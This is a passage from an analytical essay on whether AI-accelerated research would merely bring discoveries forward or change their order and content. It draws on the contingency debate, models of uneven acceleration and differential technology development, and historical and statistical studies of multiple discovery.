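A contingentist can reply that Bohm's theory never had a fair chance, because thousands of physicists developed the standard theory over decades while very few worked on Bohm's. But this is a claim about what those physicists would have achieved if they had worked on Bohm's theory instead. Inevitabilists have a standard answer to such claims, which Hacking calls "put up or shut up". They demand to see the alternative science. Kinzel describes a sharper version of this demand from the philosopher Steven French, who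 argues that if an alternative exists only as a sketch, we can't tell whether it would have worked, but if somebody has worked it out in detail, it is a theory that scientists considered and abandoned, presumably for good reasons.

Bohm's version is partly a sketch and partly worked out, so both halves of French's argument apply to it. The second half is less convincing, because Cushing disputes the claim "presumably for good reasons". De Broglie abandoned the theory because he couldn't answer an objection, and Bohm later revived it. Contingentists also complain that it is unfair to demand that they produce a rival science, since developing one takes a whole scientific community.

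Even a second scientific community might not settle whether discovery can take more than one course. Léna Soler imagines two mature versions of physics that study the same things for a long time and still can't be reconciled. An inevitabilist could always say that they haven't been reconciled *yet*. But a century of disagreement would count against the date-shift view, because that view is about every date along the way, not only the eventual outcome.

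For the same reason, the date-shift view can fail without any alternative being equally successful. The historian Peter Bowler argues that if Charles Darwin had not written *On the Origin of Species*, theories in which evolution advances toward a goal would have dominated the late nineteenth century, with no theory of natural selection to challenge them. Bowler doesn't claim that this biology would have been as good as ours. He needs only a few decades of different biology, and that would already be a different course. (His example is open to the objection that Alfred Russel Wallace had independently arrived at natural selection by 1858.)

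### Other concepts and other facts

Cushing and Nielsen both think science could have gone differently. Cushing's physicists use different concepts to describe mostly the same facts. They would describe an electron differently but see it leave the same marks on a screen. But Nielsen's aliens may know different facts. They might never have cooled a metal far enough to find a superconductor, and they might know phases of matter that we have never made.

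The date-shift view depends more on which facts and inventions AI finds than on the form of its theories. If AI physicists wrote unfamiliar equations that predicted the same experimental results and led to the same machines in the same order, most people would have little reason to care. A strict inevitabilist would still be wrong, at least if no one could translate one physics into the other.

But concepts also influence what people look for next. John Bell said it was Bohm's theory that led him to ask whether every theory with the quantum statistics must allow influences between distant events, and the answer was his theorem. At the time, Bohm's theory made no new predictions that anyone could test. It still led to a major discovery that physicists who thought in the standard way had missed for decades. (This is awkward for Cushing's imagined history, which needs the theorem in the 1920s,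 before Bohm. De Broglie's version would have had to inspire it.)

A difference in concepts can also become a disagreement about facts. Before Einstein, Hendrik Lorentz had the mathematics of special relativity, but he took it to describe the effects of moving through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Patel suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that no experiment could tell the two interpretations apart. Nielsen thought this was too strong. Around 1940, physicists measured muons, short-lived particles that form high in the atmosphere, and found that they decay more slowly than they would if time ran at the ordinary rate for them. Had Lorentz still been alive, he might have patched his theory again, but Nielsen thinks the result would have been a massive setback for it. Here the evidence favoured the concepts physicists had already chosen, as an inevitabilist would expect.

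### Is today's science stuck?

Mohamed Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, a preprint from April, applies the valley picture to science as a whole. He gives each possible scientific framework $f$ a cost $C(f)$, which is higher if the framework fails to explain things, makes calculation difficult, or obscures how nature works. Scientists reduce the cost in small steps. Mabrok's thesis is that they have reached a point $f_{\text{now}}$ where small steps no longer help much, although a better framework $f^*$ exists elsewhere, so that

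$$C(f_{\text{now}}) > C(f^*).$$

He blames habits of thought (such as a preference for linear and visual explanations), inherited mathematics, the way institutions reward research, war, and politics.

Mabrok doesn't say how to measure the three parts of the cost or how to weigh them against each other, so the inequality can't be tested directly. The argument depends on his case studies, which range from chemical bonds to the tree of life and vary a lot in strength.

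His longest is about turbulence, which still lacks a satisfactory theory. He suggests the trouble may lie partly in the Navier-Stokes equations, which treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of molecules. As evidence that other approaches do better, he cites models in which simple particles hop around a grid. These are useful, but they are largely another way to get the same behaviour as the equations. The 1986 paper he cites for them is called "Lattice-Gas Automata for the Navier-Stokes Equation". None of these models has given us the missing theory of turbulence, perhaps because turbulence is just hard.

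Statistics is a better example. Researchers adopted significance tests early in the twentieth century partly because they could do the sums by hand. Fast computers have since made it practical to use Bayesian methods, which calculate how probable a hypothesis is given the data. These methods work, but no researcher can easily switch to them alone, because journals still ask for significance tests and textbooks still teach them. Many scientists already use Bayesian methods, however, so science is following both courses.

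The history of flight is partly evidence against Mabrok's view. Before the First World War, British mathematicians rejected a theory of lift that German engineers were developing. Mabrok says the winners' theories became standard because their aircraft had won the wars. But he also says the British eventually accepted the German theory because it worked well enough. Germany's theory became standard even though Germany lost both wars. Two schools with different training and hostile governments ended up with the same answer, which is the kind of convergence Barnett and his co-authors predict.

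A later episode in the same field supports Mabrok more. In 2022 Haithem Taha and a colleague published a theory of lift based on a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics. Mabrok says it covers wings without a single sharp trailing edge, where the standard theory of 1910 fails, and includes the standard theory as a special case. If the new theory holds up, an important idea could have been found more than a century earlier. But Mabrok's only sources for it are papers by Taha's group, and one long delay doesn't show that science as a whole has settled in a poor place.

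Mabrok also considers the objection that science has had revolutions. He answers that they were too rare and too limited, since physicists gave up determinism in quantum mechanics but kept differential equations. They may have kept them because they are trapped, as he thinks, or because differential equations describe the world well. His theory needs a way to tell these two explanations apart.

He then asks whether AI could get science out of the valley. An AI system learns from what people have written, and in his view they wrote it from inside the valley. He calls this the bootstrap paradox. He thinks AI can overcome it because AI inherits the content of human science without the institutional pressures, such as careers and funding, that keep scientists where they are. The written record also contains abandoned methods and unsolved problems, and an AI system could try far more pairings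 of old methods with new problems than any person could.

This separates content from institutions too neatly. A method that went out of fashion in the 1970s has left behind fewer textbooks, worked examples and computer programs, so a system that learns from the record also picks up the bias against it. People still decide which AI projects get money and laboratory time, and reviewers still judge the results. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems propose unusual ideas and whether those ideas are any good.

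Mabrok makes a suggestion that could help with the philosophers' stalemate, which is to ask AI systems to develop science from other starting points, such as a physics that begins with Leibniz's idea of space as a set of relations, or a chemistry without bonds. Contingentists have said that they can't produce an alternative science because it would take a whole community to build one. AI systems might eventually serve as that community. If the systems had been trained on our physics, any agreement with it might be copying. Disagreement would be more informative, provided that the other physics worked as well as ours.

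Mabrok also warns that AI may do the opposite and make the present valley deeper. He thinks most scientific uses of AI so far help people solve problems faster within existing frameworks, which makes those frameworks more productive and harder to leave. This speedup, which the date-shift view also predicts, could change the course of discovery. Without AI, people might at some point have grown frustrated with an old framework and replaced it. If AI keeps that framework productive enough that nobody bothers to replace it, the world will miss a change it would otherwise have made.

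## The case that uneven acceleration changes history

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depends only on uneven acceleration, in which some kinds of research speed up much more than others and people hardly speed up at all. It doesn't depend on AI discovering anything people would have missed.

### A century in ten years

Their thought experiment squeezes the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later.

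If the Cuban missile crisis had lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine whose captain wrongly believed that war had begun, would have had less than an hour to talk the captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

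None of this would matter if people sped up too. A president who thought and talked ten times faster would experience those 20 minutes as more than three hours, so MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for uniform acceleration. But speeding up technology alone is like slowing down everything that can't keep up, including the many institutions that run on fixed schedules.

They describe an equivalent case in which technology advances at its historical pace from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. That is a tenth of a normal waking day, assuming one lasts 16 hours and 40 minutes. In both cases a person has about 61,000 waking hours to deal with a hundred years of new technology.

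The two cases aren't quite equivalent, because the compressed century is worse for anything that follows the calendar. Americans who were awake for 100 minutes a day would still hold 25 presidential elections between 1925 and 2025, whereas Americans in the compressed century would hold two. People born after the invention of the computer could be running governments by the end of the long century, but they would still be children at the end of the compressed one.

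MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that people would struggle to keep up with the faster history and would therefore make different decisions. They don't claim that this history would be worse overall, but different decisions are enough to refute the date-shift view in its full form.

### Which research speeds up most

They expect the largest speed-ups in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in high-energy particle physics and drug development.

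They still expect a hundred years' worth of progress in less than ten, partly because they average progress over all fields. Medicine and particle physics could make no progress, and the average could still reach a hundred years if mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced far enough. But a world with centuries of new mathematics and no new medicine would not match the human course of discovery at any date, so the average can be right even if the date-shift view is badly wrong.

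The record up to early 2026 mostly fits their forecast. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has predicted more than 200 million, and they estimate that doing the same by experiment would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years. But turning a predicted shape into a medicine takes much more work. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, observes that many of the best-selling drugs are proteins and that AI systems did not design them. He also thinks virus design lags behind protein design, though many groups are working on it.

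AI research is also split between thinking and waiting for experiments. By March 2025, AI systems could match experts on machine-learning problems with a time limit of about four hours, but researchers in the field often had to wait days for an experiment to finish. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for a US think tank, describes exponential improvement in coding, mathematics and scientific analysis, but predicts that new drugs will spend years in the approval process. It also says that AI improves fastest in fields with plenty of data to learn from, such as protein design. So two fields that need equally slow experiments could speed up by different amounts.

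Most of this evidence is about which tasks AI systems can do, and it is less informative about how much sooner discoveries arrive. A laboratory that analyses its results in a day instead of a month gains little if it then waits two years for the next results.

### How the order can reverse

Suppose that a technology needs $c$ years of thinking and $e$ years of experiment and building, and that AI makes the thinking $s$ times faster. The time to develop it is

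$$T = \frac{c}{s} + e.$$

Suppose a protective technology, such as a vaccine, needs 2 years of thinking and 6 years of experiment and building, while a dangerous one, such as a weapon, needs 9 years of thinking and 1 year of the rest. People working without AI would get the protection in year 8 and the weapon in year 10.

| Speed-up of thinking | Protection arrives (years) | Danger arrives (years) |
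|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.2 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| 1.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The order flips at $s = 1.4$, because the weapon needs seven more years of thinking than the vaccine but five fewer years of experiment and building, and $7/5 = 1.4$. When thinking becomes almost instant, the technology that needs less time for experiment and building comes first.

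With a tenfold speed-up, the world has the weapon but not the vaccine for 4.3 years. This would never have happened without AI, so the example fails the formal test for a pure change of dates, even though people would eventually have discovered everything AI did.

A smaller speed-up can pass the test and still matter. At $s = 1.2$ the vaccine still comes first, but its lead shrinks from two years to ten months. If making and distributing enough doses takes a year, the weapon arrives before many people have been vaccinated.

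The example assumes that work on both technologies starts in year 0 and that neither depends on the other. It puts all the thinking before all the experiments, whereas real researchers alternate between the two. It also assumes that AI speeds up all thinking equally but doesn't speed up experiments, and that nobody who foresees the weapon changes their plans.

The example also relies on protection being slow to test and build, as it often is. Vaccine developers, unlike weapon makers, have to show that their product is safe for millions of healthy people. Nielsen points out that protection against a new threat often requires a whole society to coordinate, and institutions limit how fast that can happen. His example is fire, which is much easier to start than to defend against. In 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety.

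But the protection can also be the part that mostly requires thinking. Quantum computers, once fully developed, will be able to break nearly all of today's encryption, and in *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the effort to prepare encryption that resists them in time. Designing such encryption is largely mathematics, while a quantum computer has to be built. An AI system that was better at mathematics than at laboratory work would therefore give the protection a longer lead. So uneven acceleration can cause either the danger or the protection to come first.

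### Could experiments keep up?

AI might speed up experiments as well. If it makes them $k$ times faster, the time to develop a technology becomes

$$T = \frac{c}{s} + \frac{e}{k}.$$

The order now depends only on the ratio $s/k$. If thinking and experiments both become ten times faster, the vaccine takes 0.8 years and the weapon takes 1 year, which is the human history at ten times the speed. The order flips only if thinking speeds up more than 1.4 times as much as experiments do. With thinking ten times faster, experiments would need to be more than 7.1 times faster to preserve the human order.

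MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace many physical experiments in fields such as synthetic biology and materials science. They also think AI researchers could reuse old data, run more experiments in parallel, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful ones. Robots could later do the laboratory work. They offer this as evidence that progress will be fast overall, but it is also evidence that progress will be less uneven than they suggest.

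Some of the delay in experimental fields has human causes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government's Operation Warp Speed combined guaranteed demand with simpler regulation, and Fist and colleagues say it produced a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. A government that wanted protection quickly could cut $e$ without AI, though it might not do so for a threat that hasn't appeared yet.

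Simulation will probably help some fields more than others, too. Simulations have to be checked against measurements, so they should work best in fields that already have many measurements. Some waiting is also unavoidable, because it takes five years to find out directly whether a vaccine protects people for five years.

If experiments became five times faster and thinking ten times faster, the weapon would still come first, but by less than four months instead of 4.3 years. This seems to be the best reply to the argument from uneven acceleration. Partly speeding up experiments may not preserve the human order of discovery, but it can greatly shorten the time spent out of order.

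Dependencies could also block a reversal. If nobody could start on the weapon until the vaccine existed, the vaccine would come first however fast research moved. But dependencies can run the other way, since it is usually hard to make a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen. Often there is no dependency. Drago sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them.

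Sandberg thinks many technologies develop slowly and independently, which makes their order highly contingent. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and vaccines might have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. Doctors in China were inoculating people against smallpox by 1549, and perhaps centuries earlier. This shows that the dependencies between technologies allowed a different order, but not that it was ever likely.

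### Could decisions keep up?

The human side of the argument has a similar weakness, because AI could help people decide faster. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay, proposes AI systems that forecast new dangers, help rivals negotiate, and check whether countries are keeping to a treaty. If such tools helped governments decide three times faster while technology advanced ten times faster, the people in the thought experiment would in effect be awake for five hours a day.

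MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers might help significantly, but they doubt advice would close the gap. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and political leaders serve for years at a time. Officials also have to be willing and able to use the advice. In March 2025, civil servants in the United States and Britain who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the best public AI models. Politicians already pick human advisers partly for loyalty, and they may pick AI advisers the same way.

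AI that can disrupt public debate might also arrive before AI that can help to govern it. A government could keep pace by letting AI systems make decisions. But if an AI system had Kennedy's 20 minutes to decide, we would have little reason to expect it to make the same decision he would.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important new AI capabilities with the time needed to respond to each. Capabilities can arrive faster than responses without making the world less safe, because existing restrictions may already cover the new capabilities or developers may delay their release. Safety declines only if the demands on safeguards grow faster than the safeguards improve.

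*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) goes further and presents a model in which faster science makes the world safer. Large organisations have the newest capabilities and use them for protection, while small groups that might attack get the same capabilities $T$ years later. If capabilities grow at a rate $g$ per year, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is proportional to

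$$(1+g)^T.$$

With a ten-year lag, this factor is about 1.2 when capabilities grow by 2 per cent a year and about 6.2 when they grow by 20 per cent, so faster growth gives the defenders a larger lead.

The result depends on the lag staying at ten years while everything else speeds up, so it is a case of uneven acceleration. If AI also made knowledge spread faster by the same factor, the defenders would gain nothing. The model also covers the case where AI immediately gives small groups a fraction of the newest capabilities. Faster science still helps the defenders unless small groups get all of them, but if they get half, growth at any rate can at most double the ratio that would exist without growth.

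*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a model that favours going slowly. In it, a harmful technology can become a good one as people develop fixes and institutions adapt, but this is less likely to happen quickly once the technology is in wide use. Waiting gives people time to learn how dangerous a technology is and to make it safer. The main difference between the two models is that the other one fixes how long attackers take to catch up, while this one assumes that wide use makes harm harder to repair. Both imply that acceleration would change more than the dates of discoveries.

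### Choosing the order on purpose

If some technologies can overtake others by accident, people might also arrange for the right ones to arrive first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. He doubted that a ban could stop a technology with large commercial potential, and with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But he thought people could affect how quickly technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

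*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes the strategy as changing the relative timing of innovations to reduce a particular risk. The strategy covers technologies that make a risky technology safer, such as locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and substitutes that provide the same benefits with less risk, such as solar power instead of coal.

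This argument doesn't require discovery itself to be contingent, and it is compatible with Bostrom's completion conjecture. At a tenfold speed-up, giving the vaccine a head start of slightly more than 4.3 years would restore the order that human research would have produced. The strategy can also help without changing the order, because a longer lead gives people more time to distribute the protection.

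This case requires relative timing to depend on what people do, which Barnett and his co-authors largely deny. But governments can change economic incentives. Drago cites renewable energy, which subsidies and early investment supported until it could compete with fossil fuels. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut the price by almost nine-tenths. Governments that pay for early purchases can therefore make solar power cheap sooner.

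Solar power is good evidence that policy can change when a technology arrives, but weaker evidence that policy can make protection arrive before the danger, because cheap solar power came long after people had begun burning coal on a large scale. The Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project were larger examples of acceleration, and Sandberg estimates that each brought its technology forward by at least a decade. Each also used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

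Forethought makes a more modest claim about AI tools. Companies will usually build a profitable application soon after it becomes possible, so deliberate effort might bring it forward by only weeks or months, though it could bring neglected applications forward by years. During rapid progress, even a small change could put a protective tool ahead of the danger it addresses. This works only when the two would otherwise arrive close together. With a speed-up of 1.5 in the vaccine example, the weapon comes first by four months, and a modest effort could reverse the order. At a speed-up of 10, a few months would make little difference.

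Hastening protection has a practical advantage over delaying danger because it requires less agreement. Suppose that ten organisations could each develop a dangerous technology, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of mistakenly deciding to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. By the same arithmetic, if ten funders, also deciding independently, each have a one-in-ten chance of supporting a protective technology, it has about a 65 per cent chance of getting support.

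The harder problem is knowing which technologies are protective. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to build a stealth bomber. Even a technology meant for defence can be dangerous, since a country that trusts its missile shield may be more willing to attack.

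Sometimes protection and danger come from the same knowledge. Designers of gene therapies want to know how a virus can enter human cells and avoid the immune system, and so would the designer of a biological weapon. Nielsen concludes that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world can be used for both good and harm. In the example, the vaccine and the weapon would then share much of their thinking time, so research that sped up one would speed up the other. To favor the vaccine, funders would have to concentrate on what it needs and the weapon doesn't, such as clinical trials and factories.

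Protection may also fail altogether. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences, because they would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and some future weapons may be much easier to build than to stop. The paper accepts that faster work on defences could still avoid some risks.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom applied the strategy to AI itself. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. He also expected superintelligence to shorten the time between the first dangerous self-replicating machines and an adequate defence. That is plausible if the defence is mostly a design problem, but if it also takes years to test and build, faster thinking may not help enough. In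 the vaccine example, instant thinking leaves the world with the weapon and no vaccine for five years, longer than any smaller speed-up does.

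## How often do separate researchers make the same discovery?

That example assumes that the vaccine and the weapon each need a fixed amount of work, no matter who does it. If researchers were that interchangeable, separate people or groups should often make the same discovery or invention independently, which sociologists call multiple discovery. Barnett and his co-authors cite a few famous cases, which show that it happens. To judge whether researchers are interchangeable, we also need to know how often it happens and how much later the discovery would have come if the first discoverer had worked on something else.

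### Lists of multiples

According to the magazine Heleo, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiple discoveries and inventions in 1922 and thought further research could extend it considerably. Kelly dates the entries from 1420 to 1901. They include five claimants to the steamboat and six men who each claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. But an inventor's claim to have worked independently is weak evidence, since anyone who copied a rival has a reason to deny it.

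The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery in 1961 and hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries made only once (singletons) are the exceptions that need explaining. Merton thought that somebody else would have made most of them too if the first discoverer had not published. He argued that scientists care so much about being first because they know that somebody else would otherwise get there, which the historian John Hedley Brooke considers among the more plausible arguments for the hypothesis.

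If every singleton is a multiple that somebody cut short, though, no singleton can count against the theory. A better test is a discovery that its author kept secret, so that nobody else had a reason to stop looking. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810. Cavendish found in the early 1770s that electric force falls with the square of the distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. Cavendish also found a version of Ohm's law in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it. These cases support Merton, but historians may have missed others that don't. They can easily recognise a discovery in an old notebook if somebody has made it again since, but one that nobody has rediscovered may look like a mistake.

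A more basic problem is that the lists contain only multiples. If Merton had looked through 500 discoveries to find his 264, more than half of all discoveries would be multiples. If he had looked through 50,000, about one in 200 would be. Merton (1963) pointed out that lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all noticed multiple discovery over the previous century and a half. But they couldn't tell how common it was without also counting the discoveries that were made only once.

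### What chance alone would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that multiples might be due to luck. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples get several hands and others get none. If each apple gets $\mu$ hands on average, the chance that exactly $k$ people reach for a particular apple is approximately

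$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

With $\mu = 1$, no hand reaches about 37 per cent of the apples, one hand reaches 37 per cent, and two or more hands reach 26 per cent. The psychologist Dean Simonton later developed models of the same kind. The table compares the results of Price's apple model with Merton's list.

| Number of independent discoverers | Merton's list | Chance model |
|---|---|---|
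| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The match is fairly close, although nothing in the model makes any discovery inevitable. If we put all the apples back and let the same people try again, they will again reach for about 632 different apples, but only about 400 of these will be among the 632 from the first round. So even when 42 per cent of discoveries are multiples (264 out of 632), a second run of history could miss more than a third of the discoveries made in the first. We would expect a high rate of multiples if discoveries were inevitable, but also if they were made by chance and enough people were trying.

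The model fits the last row badly, where Merton has eleven cases and chance would produce about one. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar excess of discoveries with many discoverers in data from more than 40 million journal articles. They treat papers as the same discovery if each independently displaces the same earlier reference, so that later authors cite the new paper instead of the old one. This avoids relying on anybody's list of famous cases, but it may overcount, because different inventions can displace the same thing, as cars and tractors both displaced horses.

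If the excess is real, some apples are much easier to reach than others. A discovery that would have five independent discoverers on average is missing from fewer than one history in a hundred. One with an average of 0.1 is missing from nine histories in ten. The evidence therefore fits a mixture, in which some discoveries are close to inevitable and others depend heavily on luck. The lists can't tell us how many there are of each kind. (Also, a real apple that nobody picks stays on the tree, so a discovery that one generation misses may only be late.)

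### When are two discoveries the same?

To count multiple discoveries, someone has to decide whether different people found the same thing. Thomas Kuhn (1959), in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery*, examined one of the most impressive cases. Between about 1830 and the mid-1850s, twelve European scientists and engineers each grasped part of the idea that energy changes form but never disappears.

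Kuhn found that the twelve had grasped different parts of the theory. Four of them, including James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz, stated a general principle and made some quantitative use of it. Another four calculated how much mechanical work a given amount of heat is equivalent to, but mostly stopped there. The remaining four thought that heat, light, electricity and motion were all forms of one underlying force. Even within the first group, Joule started by measuring how much a falling weight could warm a tank of water, while Robert Mayer, a ship's doctor, started from the colour of sailors' blood in the tropics. Kuhn concluded that the twelve had produced the pieces from which others soon assembled the theory, and that their work looks like a single discovery mainly to people who already know it.

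This reduces the number of true multiples, but it doesn't obviously help someone who thinks that science could have gone differently. Twelve people began in different places, and their work ended up in one theory, the conservation of energy. Someone who thinks the theory was inevitable could reasonably prefer this to twelve identical papers, because it suggests that the result didn't depend on any particular route. Unless we count energy conservation as a single discovery, the case is less favourable to the view that AI would change only the dates of discoveries, because the pieces could have come in many orders.

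Showing that two discoveries were independent can be just as hard as showing that they were the same. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) includes a case study of anaesthesia, whose claimants include Horace Wells, William Morton and Charles Jackson. But Morton had been Wells's partner in a dental practice, and he took Jackson's advice about ether. The article also discusses single-wall carbon nanotubes, which people generally credit to groups at IBM and NEC in the 1990s, despite evidence that Russian researchers had reported them in the 1950s. If that evidence is right, nanotubes are a better example of independent discovery than anaesthesia, but the discoveries were about forty years apart.

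### Starting from all the inventions

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* avoids the selection problem by choosing the inventions first and then looking for other inventors. Potter took about 190 inventions dated 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each for other people who had plausibly worked on it independently.

Potter accepted three kinds of evidence. The weakest was an earlier description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, which nobody could have built with the materials of the time. The next was a serious attempt that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's effort to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. The strongest was a second success or near-success. Potter tried to leave out copies,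 such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock seems to have started on only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

Potter found at least two separate efforts for 105 of the 190 inventions, and at least two successes or near-successes for 72. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other, and inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick first ran his in 1831. The overall rate didn't clearly change between 1800 and 1970, and it was roughly the same for chemical, mechanical and electrical inventions.

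Potter takes a high rate to mean that a second run of history would produce a similar progression of inventions, but his figures support this less than he suggests. The 72 inventions with more than one success are 38 per cent of the total, slightly below the 42 per cent that Price's lottery produces. Even if we counted all 105 as successes, the same chance model implies that a rerun would miss about a quarter of the inventions. However, a failed attempt often shows that other people wanted the invention and knew roughly how to make it, and some of them might have succeeded if the winner hadn't.

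Potter's result is also well below what some of the literature claims. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show separate teams invented almost every one at nearly the same time. He says the few exceptions often came from accidents or experimental errors. Potter found no second effort of any kind for 85 of his 190 inventions, which seems too many to be a few lucky accidents. Some of the 85 may have had other inventors whom historians haven't noticed.

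### Ordinary research

Potter's inventions are famous, unlike most research. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects estimates for more typical work, and they are much lower.

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics. Sixty-three per cent said they had been scooped at some point in their careers, meaning that somebody else had published their result first. But only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. The two answers are compatible, because someone who does forty projects with that risk has about a 64 per cent chance of being scooped at least once.

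Another study followed new technical terms in evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011. Of 3,488 terms that stayed in use, 197 (5.6 per cent) appeared in more than one paper in the year they were introduced. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is a more plausible figure for separate researchers.

The figure is lower still for patents. Until 2013, when two applicants claimed the same invention, the US patent office held a proceeding to determine who had invented it first. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, while inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period. Even if every case was a true multiple, the rate would be about 0.02 per cent.

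These studies use different definitions, and the patent figure counts only cases where both rivals applied and the patent office noticed the overlap. But definitions alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 38 per cent and 2 or 3 per cent. Clancy attributes the gap to important problems attracting more people, and Potter agrees. If so, the famous multiples are mainly evidence about discoveries that people could see were worth making.

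### Racing for the same protein

The best evidence on individual discoveries comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, they normally deposit each shape in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that keeps it confidential until the paper appears. The archive therefore contains cases in which two teams finished the same work before either knew the other's result. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the archive's records to find these races and compare the winners with the losers.

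The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations. In an earlier version of the study, Hill and Stein reported that scooped teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. So the race mostly determines who gets the credit. Without the winning team, another team would still have found the protein's shape, usually not much later.

Proteins are also a nearly ideal case for agreement, because a protein's shape is a fact of nature and two competent teams who study the same protein should get the same answer. Yet Clancy reports from Hill and Stein's earlier work that only 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer in this sense. Biologists who worked on the same protein agreed on its shape, but biologists usually worked on different proteins. So even when each question has only one right answer, the order in which people ask the questions can vary.

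Scientific potential affects the order of discoveries, though. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein argue that the projects with the greatest potential attract the most competitors, who then rush their work. According to Clancy, the protein with the most deposits in their data had almost fifty times as many as the typical protein. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine published by Hill's business school, reports that teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months faster than teams with lower-priority proteins, and that their work was significantly worse. Competition therefore makes the most promising discoveries more certain and slightly earlier, but somewhat lowers the quality of the work.

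The same article weakens Merton's argument from scientists' fear of being scooped. Scientists expected a scooped project to get 59 per cent fewer citations, nearly three times the real penalty. Since they misjudged the penalty so badly, they may also misjudge how likely they are to be scooped.

### When a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happens when an important scientist stops working. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists lived.

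After a leading scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more. These newcomers drew on a different body of earlier research, whereas we might expect interchangeable researchers to continue the same work. Their papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. The leading scientists and their circles seem to have deterred outsiders while the scientists were alive.

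This is evidence that particular people affect what a field studies, which the scooping data can't show. It doesn't show that any discovery was lost. The newcomers may have found things that the old circle would have found later, and others may have finished the dead scientists' projects after a delay. Citations also don't show whether two papers have the same content. But even a delay can change the order of discoveries, and a field has taken a different course if it turns to a new body of literature for a decade.

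### How long does a missed discovery stay missed?

Clancy uses the rates of multiple discovery to estimate how long the world would wait if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a chance $p$ of making the discovery in any year, the chance that it is still missing after $n$ years is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

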